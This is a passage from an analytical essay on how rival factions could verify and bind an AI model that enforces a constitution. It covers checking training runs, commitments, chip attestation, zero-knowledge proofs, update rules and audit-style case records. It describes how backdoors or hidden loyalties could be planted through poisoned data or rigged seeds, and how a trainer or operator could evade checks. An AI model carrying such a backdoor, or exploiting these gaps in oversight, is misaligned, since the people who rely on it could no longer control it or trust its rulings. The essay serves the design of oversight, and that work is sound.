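Suppose the Highlands lacks the resources for a full replay and instead replays a random share f of the steps. Each altered step then has a 1 − f chance of being missed. The chance of missing all k altered steps is about (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of steps replayed | 1 altered step | 10 altered steps | 100 altered steps |
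|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Checking 5% of the training steps would very likely catch a company that tampered with a hundred of them, but the company might need to tamper with only one. It could train a different model in private, then claim that step 40,000 turned the declared weights into those of the private model. Every later step would be genuine, so only somebody who replayed step 40,000 would see the substitution, and a 5% sample would miss it 95% of the time.

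Such a jump might also be visible because the weights would change far more between two published copies than in a normal hundred steps. An older method, proof-of-learning, relied on this and replayed the segments with the largest changes. A company that knew this would spread the substitution over a hundred small steps, which random sampling catches. Using both methods would make cheating harder. Still, with the treasury at stake, checking every segment is worth the money, because it doesn't depend on guessing how the company would cheat.

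When the factions sample steps, they have to choose them after the company has published every hash. If the company knew in advance which 4,000 steps they would replay, it could tamper with any of the other 77,000.

### Letting a rival train it too

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a training run without replaying it step by step. Most of the researchers were from Gensyn, the company that later trained Open-1B. A customer gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts the weights if they all match. If the weights differ, at least one trainer has made a mistake or cheated, and a referee with an ordinary computer can find out who.

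Suppose the Highlands and the Delta each pay for a training run the length of Open-1B's and get different weights. Each sends the referee hashes of twenty copies of its weights, saved at even intervals during training. The referee finds the last copy on which they agree, which narrows the dispute to about 4,050 steps. Both trainers repeat those steps, again saving twenty copies, and the referee narrows the dispute to about 200 steps. Two more rounds narrow it to one. The repeated work is less than 6% of the original training, and the parties exchange only short hashes.

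The referee then examines the disputed training step, which is a long list of operations, each with inputs and an output. The trainers send a hash for each, and the referee finds the earliest operation on which they disagree. If a trainer used the wrong operation or input, the referee can tell from the agreed design and the earlier hashes. Otherwise, both trainers ran the same operation on the same numbers but claim different results, so the referee does that one calculation. Even the largest operations can be broken into pieces that need only tens of megabytes of memory.

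If at least one trainer is honest, the referee will accept the honest result. If all of them cheat, the referee may accept a wrong one. Arun and colleagues worry about how a customer could be confident that somebody in a market of trainers was honest. The Highlands can solve this by being one of the trainers. When it shared control with two keys out of three, the Port and the Delta could combine against it. Here they can't outvote it, because a calculation settles the dispute, and the Highlands doesn't have to rely on the referee because any faction can repeat that calculation on a laptop.

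Checking the training requires at least one extra training run, and making the arithmetic repeatable adds further overhead. Arun and colleagues measured that overhead as 67% when training a model of about a billion weights on one large GPU, and 374% on a smaller one. The second figure is close to the fivefold increase for Open-1B. The first is probably too low for a big run, because the comparison was with ordinary software doing a slower kind of arithmetic on a single chip. A cryptographic proof that the training was correct would need no rival trainer and no replay, but when they wrote, it took at least ten thousand times as much computation as the training itself.

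Verde also assumes that the company will hand its recipe and data to the other trainers. A company that regards them as trade secrets may refuse.

### A recorder beside the trainer

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check training while the trainer keeps its methods private. A recording program runs alongside the training software on the trainer's own machines. At each step, it records a hash of the text and fingerprints of the weights before and after. A calculation based on those records then determines whether to replay the step, so the trainer commits to a result before learning whether it will be checked. About 1% of steps are replayed. The program signs its records in a chain, which anyone can later check with little computation.

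The fingerprint makes the method fast. At every step, the program combines the model's weights with a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much shorter result instead of the billions of weights themselves. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves this result the same must alter a great many weights. They also tried to change how a model of 100 million weights behaved on chosen texts without changing its fingerprint, and could not make a meaningful change that went undetected. On a model of 2.02 billion weights, the recorder added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory.

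The records would have settled one of the Highlands' earlier worries, because anyone with a copy of a document can check whether the training used it. The Highlands could have looked up its past disputes and found that the company had left them out.

The recorder is the weak point because it runs on machines that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour, extract the code or modify it without spoiling the chain. The recorder resembles Chaum's vault but has no sealed container. Liu and Sharma also describe a stricter version that replaces the disguise with a cryptographic proof, but it is slower, and the overheads above are for the disguised version. They designed the system for researchers checking whether a rival's published result is real, and it seems well suited to that, but a company with a country's revenue at stake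 could spend years trying to break the disguise.

Their near-certain detection rates also assume that whoever cheats spreads the undeclared text evenly over the run. If only one step were altered, a check of 1% of the steps would catch it one time in a hundred.

| | Extra cost | Who replays | What the Highlands relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | about five times ordinary training | anyone, any step | honest coverage of every step, and the shared library |
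| Verde | at least one more full run, plus slower arithmetic | rival trainers, then a referee for one operation | one honest trainer, which it can be itself |
| Training Witnesses | at most 19% more time | the trainer's own machine, about 1% of steps | the trainer's failure to break the recorder |

### Who picks the seed

Replaying a training run reuses the trainer's own random numbers, so it cannot reveal whether the trainer rigged them. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and plants an undetectable backdoor solely by tampering with the random numbers. They suggest having the customer supply the numbers, requiring the trainer to prove that it drew them fairly, or having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

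Open-1B's design already limits the trainer, because all the randomness comes from one seed. A trainer can try different seeds but cannot shape individual draws. Donaghy and colleagues chose 42, a number that programmers often use as a joke, and there is no reason to suspect it. But a dishonest trainer could pick a seed that keeps certain documents out of training. Open-1B had about 450 billion tokens of text available and stopped after 400 billion, so training left out about 11% of the documents in each source, and the seed determined which ones. Suppose an enforcer's training data contained five documents explaining the Highlands' claim to its mines. About one seed in 60,000 would leave out all five. The trainer could find such a seed by reshuffling the document list, without any training, then declare the complete data and an innocent-looking seed, and pass a replay of every step.

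The factions can prevent this by drawing the seed together after the company has published hashes of the data and the recipe, so that it can no longer change either. They can use a procedure that goes back to the computer scientist Manuel Blum's 1981 method for tossing a coin over the telephone. In a small version, each faction secretly picks a number from 0 to 999. The Port picks 412, the Delta 77 and the Highlands 903. If they announced their numbers in turn, the last faction to speak could choose its number to get whatever total it wanted.

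Each faction first publishes a commitment, which is a hash of its number joined to a long random string. Without the string, a rival could hash all thousand possible numbers and see which one matched. Once all three commitments are public, the factions reveal their numbers and strings, and everybody recomputes the hashes to check that no faction has changed its number. The numbers add up to 1,392, and the last three digits give the seed, 392. A real draw would use much larger numbers.

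If the Highlands picked its number at random, every seed from 0 to 999 is equally likely, whatever the other two picked and even if they colluded. The same holds for the Port and the Delta. No faction has to trust the others, so the draw also gives them the shared confidence that a private test would not.

The one remaining way to cheat is for the last faction to reveal, say the Highlands, to work out that the seed will be 392 and, if it dislikes that, claim to have lost its string. The factions can require a deposit that a faction loses if it doesn't reveal its string. They can also agree to continue the draw with the other two numbers, which would make the seed 489. The Highlands could then choose between two seeds, which is of little use to somebody who needs to try 60,000. Once the hashes are out, the factions can hold another draw of the same kind to decide which steps to replay.

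### A faithful copy of an unfair recipe

A perfect replay proves only that the company followed the recipe it declared. If the declared data included a thousand essays on the wisdom of the Port's governors, every hash would still match. An audit makes the auditor certain what the model read, but not which biases it may have, and the Open-1B data alone contains 332 million documents. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing does not remove biases from a model, but they go too far in saying that it lets an auditor be certain which ones may be present.

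Nobody will read all the training documents, and a few hundred poisoned ones might be enough to plant a backdoor. The company could even include those in the published collection and hope nobody noticed. The factions would still be better off than before, because they can search the text, unlike the weights. The evidence would also stay public, so an investigator could find in the tenth year what everyone had missed in the first. That might deter a company that worried about its reputation.

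Searching works less well when the harm isn't visible in the text. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues trained a model only on lists of numbers generated by another model that had a preference for owls. The trained model developed the same preference when the two shared the same starting model.

The recipe also depends on choices made before the record begins. Gensyn took its web pages from public collections that other groups had already filtered, partly with small AI models that score a page for quality. From one collection it kept only documents with an educational score of at least 3 out of 5, about a quarter of the total. If a scoring model had learned to rate the Highlands' dialect as poor writing, it would have thrown out most of what the Highlands had published, and a replay that started with the filtered collection would not reveal the loss.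 The factions could also ask to replay the filtering, then the training of the scoring model, and so on back through a chain like the earlier compilers behind Thompson's.

Even so, they would be arguing about something they could all look at. Negotiators can settle whether to include the Highlands' disputes in translation, or how to rate a ruling on armed guards, and could then use a replay to hold the company to what they decided.

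If the factions draw the seed together, and the Highlands replays every step of both stages of training with a library its own engineers wrote, the foreign company can no longer secretly depart from the recipe. The Highlands is still vulnerable to whoever wrote the recipe and collected the data, including the company, which understands both far better than any negotiator. It is also vulnerable to the chip makers if every machine it can buy has the same flaw. And these checks do nothing to stop the agency in the Port from receiving the verified weights and then running something else.

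## The view that the operator can be bound to a fixed model

Cryptographic methods can check a model's identity, and so can catch the agency in the Port if it loads a different file on the morning of a ruling.

### One line for the whole enforcer

Swapping the weights is only one way to change an enforcer, so the factions would first list every file that can affect a ruling, including the weights, the system prompt with its paragraph on doubtful cases, the program that runs the model, any filter on its answers, and the settings that control how random those answers are. An engineer from each faction would then compute a hash of every file. A common hash function turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and moving one comma in the prompt produces a very different string. The engineers would write the hashes down in an agreed order and hash that list too, producing a single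 64-character string that identifies the whole enforcer.

Hashing is practical even for large models. A processor that hashes two gigabytes a second would take about 23 minutes to hash the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3, and several processors could split the job by hashing separate pieces.

Each faction signs the line and publishes it where nobody can alter it later. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) suggests a newspaper or a government gazette. In 1995 a company founded by the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta began printing a weekly hash among the small ads of the New York Times, so back-dating a document would have meant replacing every old copy of the paper. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) describes a scheme for auditing secret records that prevents back-dating with a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

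The published line is a cryptographic commitment, because the company can't later produce a different file that matches it. If the files are public, a plain hash is enough. If the company keeps the prompt secret, it has to add a long random string to the prompt before hashing it, as the factions did with their numbers when they drew the training seed.

Every ruling would come with a short record containing the enforcer's line, the hash of the order and the hash of the ruling. The Highlands could hash its own copy of the wardens' order to check whether the agency gave the enforcer a doctored one. But it couldn't tell whether the enforcer's line was true, because the agency could keep the agreed files on one machine, copy their hash onto every ruling, and run something else on another. Grok's published prompts had the same weakness.

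### The same rule for everyone

Kroll and his colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, wrote about governments that use software to choose which taxpayers to audit or which applicants receive a visa. Publishing the rules the software follows can defeat them, since tax evaders who know the warning signs will avoid them. Kroll's group therefore asked what an agency could prove about a rule it kept secret, and proposed a standard they call procedural regularity. Under this standard, the agency must apply the same rule to every case and fix that rule before it knows whose cases will come up. Anyone who has the rule and the facts of a case must be able to reproduce the decision, and if the rule involves chance, no interested party may control the draw.

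To show this, the agency first publishes a commitment to its rule. For each case, it publishes separate commitments to the facts and the decision, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed decision. The proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of that statement. A taxpayer can check it without seeing the rule or anyone else's tax return, and a court can later order the agency to open the commitments.

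The company could therefore keep the enforcer's weights secret and still prove that each ruling came from the committed file. With the weights secret, the Delta's drafting office could no longer rehearse on its own copy, but the Highlands could no longer test the enforcer privately either.

Randomness needs care because language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same model can rule differently on the same case. Suppose the enforcer would void the wardens' order in three runs out of ten. An agency that wanted it voided could run the case ten times in private, with a 97% chance of getting at least one such ruling, and publish that ruling with a valid proof. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the machine that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets.

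Their remedy is to compute all the random numbers in a case from one seed. The seed combines a secret value that the agency committed to well in advance, a number supplied by the person affected, and a case identifier that nobody can change. The agency could also try to get the results it wants by changing the order in which it takes cases, so it may have to commit to that order too.

One rule for everybody can still be a bad rule. For example, a program that voided every order from the Highlands would satisfy the standard. Kroll and his colleagues acknowledge that verifying a program against its specification doesn't show whether the specification is lawful or good policy. But a proof can cover more than consistency. In one of their examples, the software recomputes its decision with the person's gender reversed, and the proof shows that the two decisions match. An enforcer could do the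 same with the names of the factions, using the real order instead of a test case. That would roughly double the computing, and the factions would have to agree on which words to swap.

### Asking the chip

Remote attestation is the cheaper way to find out what the agency is running. When the manufacturer makes a chip, it puts a private key inside and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the program being loaded. That program, which engineers from all three factions have read, hashes the weights and the prompt and stops if the hashes don't match the committed line. The Highlands then sends the machine a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing the number and the hash of the program. The Highlands checks the manufacturer's certificate, the chip's signature and the hash. Because the number is new, the agency can't reuse last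 month's report.

The report describes one moment, but the ruling may come an hour later. To link the ruling to the report, the agreed program creates a new signing key in the chip's protected memory, and the chip includes the public half in its report. The program signs every ruling with the private half. A ruling with a valid signature therefore came from the agreed files, unless somebody extracted the key.

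Large services already work this way. In 2017, the messaging app Signal announced a system that lets a phone check the software on Signal's server before sending it the owner's contacts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone to process, and the phone sends them only to servers that can show they are running software Apple has released for inspection. NVIDIA's H100, the chip on which Gensyn trained Open-1B, can also sign reports. An enforcer the size of Kimi K3 would need at least 35 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the Highlands would need a valid report from every one.

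All these reports depend on the manufacturer being trustworthy. Whoever holds its master key can certify a "chip" that is really a program on an ordinary computer, and that program will sign any report the agency wants. The Highlands would be less vulnerable to the agency in the Port, but newly vulnerable to a foreign manufacturer and to any government that can give the manufacturer orders. Crypto AG's customers were in a similar position. Outsiders can inspect the software for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, but they must trust Apple that the servers run it, because Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers.

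*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) lists this reliance on a central party among the drawbacks of trusted hardware, along with side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as a chip's timing or power use. Anyone with physical access to a machine can also attack the hardware directly, and the agency has the machines in its own building.

The factions could reduce the risk by running every case on chips from two manufacturers in different countries and accepting a ruling only when both produce it. The agency would then need help from both manufacturers. But different chips round differently, so the two rulings might not match word for word. The factions would have to use Gensyn's slower repeatable arithmetic or compare only whether each machine voided the order.

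### Proving the arithmetic

With a zero-knowledge proof, the Highlands wouldn't need to rely on the manufacturer, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on which machine did the computation. Even if the agency ran the enforcer on a compromised computer, a false ruling would fail the check.

Most of a language model's work is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck lets someone verify an enormous sum without computing it. For example, suppose the agency claims that the values of 2x + 3xy + 1 add up to 11 when x and y can each be 0 or 1. (The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6.) The Highlands asks the agency to add up over y only and leave x open, and the agency sends 7x + 2. Setting x to 0 and 1 gives 2 and 9, which add up to 11 as claimed.

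The Highlands now picks a random x, say 5, for which the agency's formula gives 37. The agency has to justify the 37, so it sends the original formula with x set to 5, which is 15y + 11. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 11 and 26, which add up to 37. The Highlands then picks a random y, say 4, for which 15y + 11 gives 71. The Highlands works out the original formula once, at x = 5 and y = 4, and gets 10 + 60 + 1 = 71, so it accepts the claim.

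If the agency had claimed a total of 12, it would have needed a false first formula, such as 8x + 2. Two different straight lines cross at one point at most, so the false formula and the true one would almost certainly give different values at a random x. At x = 5 the false formula gives 42, and the agency would have to defend that value with another false formula. The Highlands does the last calculation itself, and the result would almost certainly not match the agency's claim. Real systems choose x from about 2^255 numbers, so the chance of a false total passing is negligible. Each extra variable doubles the length of the sum but adds only one round of questions, so 23 rounds can check more than eight million terms.

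The agency proves a model's whole computation by linking such checks, from the answer back through every layer to the question. Its commitments to the weights prevent it from changing them during the proof.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) gives the newest figures for large models. In its scheme, a company commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the company proves how well the committed model predicts them. This order prevents the company from adjusting the model to the texts. "PoT" stands for proof of training, but the proof doesn't cover how the company trained the model. The paper also gives figures for an earlier system, Kaizen, which does prove training steps.

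| What the company proves | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| one training step (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | about 15 minutes |
| a test result on 512 tokens (zkLLMPoT) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| a test result on 512 tokens (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Checking a zkLLMPoT proof takes less than half a second, so every faction could do it on its own computer. The method can also prove the gap between a model's results on two sets of texts, so the Highlands could choose a test that addresses its concerns. For example, it could submit pairs of orders that differ only in the factions' names and learn the gap without seeing the weights.

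Liang and colleagues estimated the time for a complete proof by timing the main operations separately, on one NVIDIA A100 chip with synthetic data, and adding up the results. The proofs are also about a copy of the model whose weights are rounded to a fixed number of digits. The agency would have to use that copy as the enforcer, because a proof about a similar model wouldn't show what the enforcer did.

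Proving a ruling should take about as much work as proving a test result. A model's choice of each word depends only on the words before it, so one pass over the finished text is enough to check them all. The difficulty is scale, since Kimi K3 has about 215 times as many weights as the largest model in the table. Over the range Liang and colleagues studied, a model 104 times larger took 8.3 times as long to prove. If that trend continued, a proof for Kimi K3 would take about 25 minutes on one chip. If time grew in proportion to size, it would take nearly eight hours. Both are crude extrapolations, and one chip could not hold the model. Committing to the weights would take another four or five days for each new version.

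Those times are for 512 tokens, which is about a page. Length is a worse problem than size because a language model compares every word with the others, so that part of the work grows with the square of the length. A budget of 300,000 tokens is 586 times as long as the test text and needs about 343,000 times as many comparisons. For the fastest of the small models, proving one step of the comparison work took at least 23 seconds. At that rate, proving the same step for the full budget would take one chip three months. A hundred chips could do it in about a day, but that model has only 1.3 billion weights and would make a poor judge.

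The agency could therefore commit to every ruling when it makes it, and prove only those that a faction disputes. This already looks practical for a modest-sized model and a two-page order about forest wardens, but proving that a leading model processed a nine-hundred-page budget correctly is not yet feasible.

ZKPROV applies the same mathematics to provenance, tying a model's answer to a training collection that some authority has approved. Namazi and colleagues report making the proofs in under a second because they don't prove each training step. The proofs guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the approved data. That would help the Highlands show that its past disputes were part of the training, but it doesn't obviously rule out the company adding a few essays praising the Port.

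### What a fixed model costs

A commitment to a fixed model prevents repairs as effectively as it prevents tampering. Suppose that in the sixth year the Port buys two hundred armed drones and lists them as surveying equipment. The company trained the enforcer before anyone in the country had armed drones, and the enforcer allows the purchase. The mistake is obvious to everyone, but correcting it would mean breaking the seal that all three factions fought for.

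Replacing the model means repeating all the checks. The engineers need a new line, which takes minutes. If the repair involved training, they also need to replay that training, and the auditors have to start again because training that fixes one fault can change rulings on other subjects. Editing the prompt avoids the replay but still requires a new audit. In So and Imas's experiment, two sentences about who the model reported to shifted its advice.

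Frequent updates also give a cheat more chances to bias the enforcer. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of carrying a bias that the audit misses. With one update a year, the chance of at least one such bias over twenty years is 18%. With four a year, it is 55%. An enforcer that the factions never update avoids this risk, but it becomes more outdated as the country changes, and lawyers keep finding weaknesses in it.

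People tend to skip checks when a fault is urgent. Kroll and colleagues report that software for American voting machines needs certification in many places, but officials have often installed uncertified versions under pressure to fix a bug or add a feature. Updates made just before the 2012 presidential election led to a lawsuit in Ohio. The factions should therefore agree in advance on how to change the enforcer.

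### An update rule for three factions

The rule could go like this.

1. Whoever wants a change publishes the new enforcer's line, the files behind it and the reason for it. If the change involved training, they also publish the data and the recipe.
2. A notice period of ninety days begins. If anyone alters a file, it begins again.
3. The auditors choose their tests only now, after the line is public, and publish them with the results. They also run the old and new versions on every order from the past two years and list the rulings that differ.
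4. All three factions sign the new line. The program on the chips loads only a line that has three signatures and a higher version number than the last, so the agency can't bring back an old version with its genuine signatures.
5. The new version judges only orders filed after it takes over. Earlier orders stay with the version that was in force when they arrived, so nobody can time an update to decide a pending case.

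The weak point is that the repair needs a third signature, from the Port, which has its drones and no reason to sign. The factions could let each version expire after five years, so that refusing to sign would only delay a change, but they would have to decide what happens if no new version is ready. If the old version stayed in force, the expiry date would have no effect. If enforcement stopped, any faction that wanted to be free of the constitution would only have to wait. A panel of human judges, named in advance, could take over until the factions agree. The panel would be slow and all three factions would dislike it, which would give each of them a reason to sign.

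The notice period causes a different problem, because publishing the reason for a repair tells everybody about the loophole ninety days before it closes. Software companies usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, but here secrecy would mean changing the enforcer for reasons that some factions couldn't see. An exception to the fifth step would be better. Rulings on orders that use the loophole would be provisional during that period, and the new version would review them when it took over. The Port could still buy its drones in those ninety days, but it would risk losing the money.

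### A constitution that outlasts its cryptography

The scheme also has to survive changes in the mathematics behind it. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, tells the history of public-key cryptography, which provides the signatures in this scheme. The first fully practical method, RSA, dates from 1978. In 2005 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, urged people to switch to a newer method based on elliptic curves. Ten years later it told those who hadn't switched not to spend much on the change, because quantum computers might one day break both methods. In 2024 NIST released standards designed to resist quantum computers. People who followed official advice would have changed their methods twice in less than fifty years, and many constitutions are much older than that.

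The advice changes because nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would mean solving a particular mathematical problem efficiently, but how hard that problem is remains an open question.

AI has made this more pressing. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, in *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected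 and that they will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and wanted organizations to speed up the transition to them. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this confidence seems to concern lattice research Anthropic had already published, not the private disclosures. NIST is also reviewing its older standards and plans to retire them earlier. The previous date for RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes was the end of 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Eight large companies backed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

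The newer methods may not last either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that was designed to resist quantum computers but was not in production use. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the measure of readiness is agility, the ability to change methods, rather than faith in any one of them.

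To plan for this, the factions need to know what each part of their scheme relies on and what somebody could do if it failed, but not which algorithms are affected.

| Part of the scheme | What it relies on | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| the enforcer's line | a hash function | the company could show a different file that matches the line |
| signatures on updates | public-key signatures | somebody could forge a faction's consent |
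| chip reports | public-key signatures, with a key fixed in the chip | somebody could fake a report from an honest machine |
| zkLLMPoT's proofs | elliptic curves | the company could prove a false result |

Signatures on updates are the easiest to replace, since the factions can issue new keys. They can also sign everything with two methods at once, so that a forger would have to break both. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST report by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), discusses such hybrid signatures. Chip reports are the hardest to replace, because the manufacturer puts the key in at the factory. If the chip can't use a new method, the factions have to buy new machines. Splitting a key among the factions by Shamir's method doesn't rely on the unproven difficulty of any problem, so it won't become obsolete in this way.

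zkLLMPoT's commitments hide the weights perfectly, however powerful computers become. But the company can't switch to a different set of weights when opening a commitment only as long as a problem about elliptic curves remains hard to solve. If that problem became easy, the old proofs alone would still reveal nothing about the weights, but they would no longer bind the company to one set of weights.

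Hash functions also become less secure over time, usually with some warning. In 2005 researchers described a theoretical way to find two files with the same hash under SHA-1, then in wide use, and in 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced such a pair. The danger is greatest when the company making the commitment is cheating, because it can write both files. Finding a file that matches somebody else's 256-bit hash should take about 2^256 attempts, but a company that writes both files needs only about 2^128 to find a matching pair. It could then submit the honest file for audit and use the other later.

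The factions can renew a commitment if they act before the old hash function fails. Suppose they published the enforcer's line in 2027 and a better function becomes standard in 2040. Each faction checks its own copy of the files against the old line, then computes a new line with the new function. All three sign a dated statement containing both lines, using a current signature method, and publish it. Anyone who doubts the enforcer in 2060 can check the files against the new line. The statement shows that these files matched the old line in 2040, when nobody could yet have made a false match, so they are the files from 2027.

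The factions should renew on a fixed schedule, perhaps every five years, because a renewal made after the break proves nothing. By then the company might already have a second file that matches the old line. The same procedure preserves old rulings, chip reports and proofs. The factions hash each record together with its signatures and certificates and include the hash in the dated statement. A signature that anybody could forge in 2050 is still good evidence if the factions can show that it existed in 2040.

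The Highlands might not learn of a weakness in the signature method in time. The two companies and the US government knew about the December weaknesses before the public did, and the public still doesn't know which algorithms are involved. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the companies' cryptography research and wants a "first look" at any future findings. Kroll and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which NIST approved a method for generating random numbers in 2007 and it later emerged that the NSA had very likely built a backdoor into it. If the foreign company building the enforcer were one of the few that knew of a weakness, it could forge a signature that the Highlands would accept as genuine. Using two signature methods from different countries' standards bodies would make this harder.

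The agency in the Port can no longer replace the enforcer or edit its prompt on its own, because the files are committed, chips from two makers report what they run, and every update needs three signatures. The Highlands is still vulnerable to the two chip makers acting together, to whoever first learns to break the signatures, and to a rival that refuses to sign a repair. It is also as vulnerable as before to the foreign company, because the agency must now run the committed model unchanged even if it contains a hidden loyalty.

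## The view that decisions should be checked, not the machine

A rule against changing the enforcer after it is handed over does not remove a loyalty that a company hid in it beforehand. Election officials have a similar problem with voting machines, since nobody can be sure that long and complicated software hasn't been rigged. One school of thought in that field gave up trying to be sure and instead wants a paper record good enough that people could find out who won even if the software were rigged.

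### Paper ballots

Rivest and Wack (2006) named this property in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*. They call a system software-independent if no unnoticed change or mistake in its programs could alter the result without leaving people a way to find out. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory does not qualify, because if its software moves one vote in ten to another candidate, a recount reads the same false numbers. A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them does qualify, because people can count the paper by hand.

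Rivest (2008) imagines an adversary who can secretly replace any of the software, and asks whether the adversary could rig the election without fear of detection. The paper's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Rivest thinks other checks fall short for reasons that also apply to an AI enforcer. Testing machines on election day works only if nobody signals to the malicious code that it is being tested, and such a signal is a backdoor trigger. Confirming that a machine runs the certified software does not show that the software is free of errors.

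Counting every paper ballot by hand is slow, so *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains how to check a result by counting only a small sample. Officials first choose a risk limit, which is the largest chance they will accept that the audit lets a wrong result stand. Suppose they choose 10%, and the reported winner has 60% of the valid votes. They start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random, multiplying the number by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. They stop and accept the result if the number rises above 9.9, and they count every ballot if it falls below 0.011.

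The audit could stop after fourteen votes in a row for the winner. On average it needs about 120 ballots if the winner really has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55%, and 3,860 at 52%. The number of people who voted hardly affects these figures. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 could have confirmed Barack Obama's win there.

All of this depends on the paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark say that unless officials can show that nobody has altered, added or lost any ballots, the audit "might be mere theater".

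### What would play the part of the ballot

A published case record is the closest equivalent an enforcer has to a ballot. It would contain the order or budget under review, everything the parties filed, the clause the enforcer applied, its ruling and its reasons. It would also give the 64-character string that identifies the enforcer's files and the seed for any random choices.

The factions could then check a ruling in two ways. Their engineers could run the same record through their own copies of the enforcer and see whether they get the same ruling. Their lawyers could read the record and judge whether the ruling is sound.

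The lawyers have a harder job than people counting ballots. Lindeman and Stark assume that every ballot has a correct reading under rules that officials settled before the audit, but nobody has settled whether four hundred canal guards with rifles are an armed unit. A reader can catch a ruling that ignores a filed document or contradicts last month's ruling, but honest readers will disagree on the hardest cases.

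An AI model's stated reasons still help people check its decisions, even though they may not be what caused those decisions. A lawyer can judge an argument without knowing the motive behind it. Suppose the enforcer says it let the canal guards stand because a canal is not a border. The Highlands can quote that reason the next time it wants to arm people away from a border. If the enforcer then rules the other way, everyone can see the contradiction. An enforcer with a hidden loyalty to the Port would have to keep inventing reasons that help the Port now without hurting it in later cases.

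The record must also be complete. Rivest gives the example of polling places that use paper ballots but keep the list of who has voted only on a computer. Nobody can then check that the number of ballots matches the number of voters, so the result again depends on trusting the computer's software. The enforcer's record would have a similar gap if it left out cases. The Highlands knows when the enforcer voids one of its own orders, but it might never hear of a Delta order that the enforcer let through. So every filing needs a number and a signed receipt, and the published list has to include the orders that passed. If banks refuse to pay on any order missing from the list, nobody gains by leaving one out.

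### Running the case again

Running a finished model is called inference, and it is deterministic if the same input always gives exactly the same output. Fixing the seed does not guarantee this, because the rounding that makes repeated training runs disagree also affects inference. In a busy data centre, the sequence of the additions, and so the rounding, can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. Hatta credits Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this in 2025 as the main cause. The differences are minute, but when two words are almost equally likely to come next, a difference that small can decide between them, and the rest of the ruling depends on that word. The agency in the Port and the engineers in the Highlands could therefore get different rulings on the same order without either of them cheating.

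The fixes now slow models down much less than they once did. Hatta puts the overhead of a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, at about 34%. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report in *EigenAI* that their routines run at 95% to 98% of normal speed. They ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with NVIDIA H100 chips, and all 10,000 runs matched exactly. When they compared an H100 with an older A100, none matched.

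Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, wrote with rival states in mind and found that ordinary software may not need changing. Two runs agreed to the last bit if they used the same type of chip, the same software and the same number of simultaneous requests, so the operator only has to record these. Cankaya found real randomness in just a few routines for models with compressed weights, and the factions could avoid those routines. Checkers may not even need the same type of chip, because Cankaya's program reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. However, it was tested on a model of only four billion weights, mostly one block at a time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) instead changes the arithmetic so that three generations of chips agree, but so far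 for only one kind of layer.

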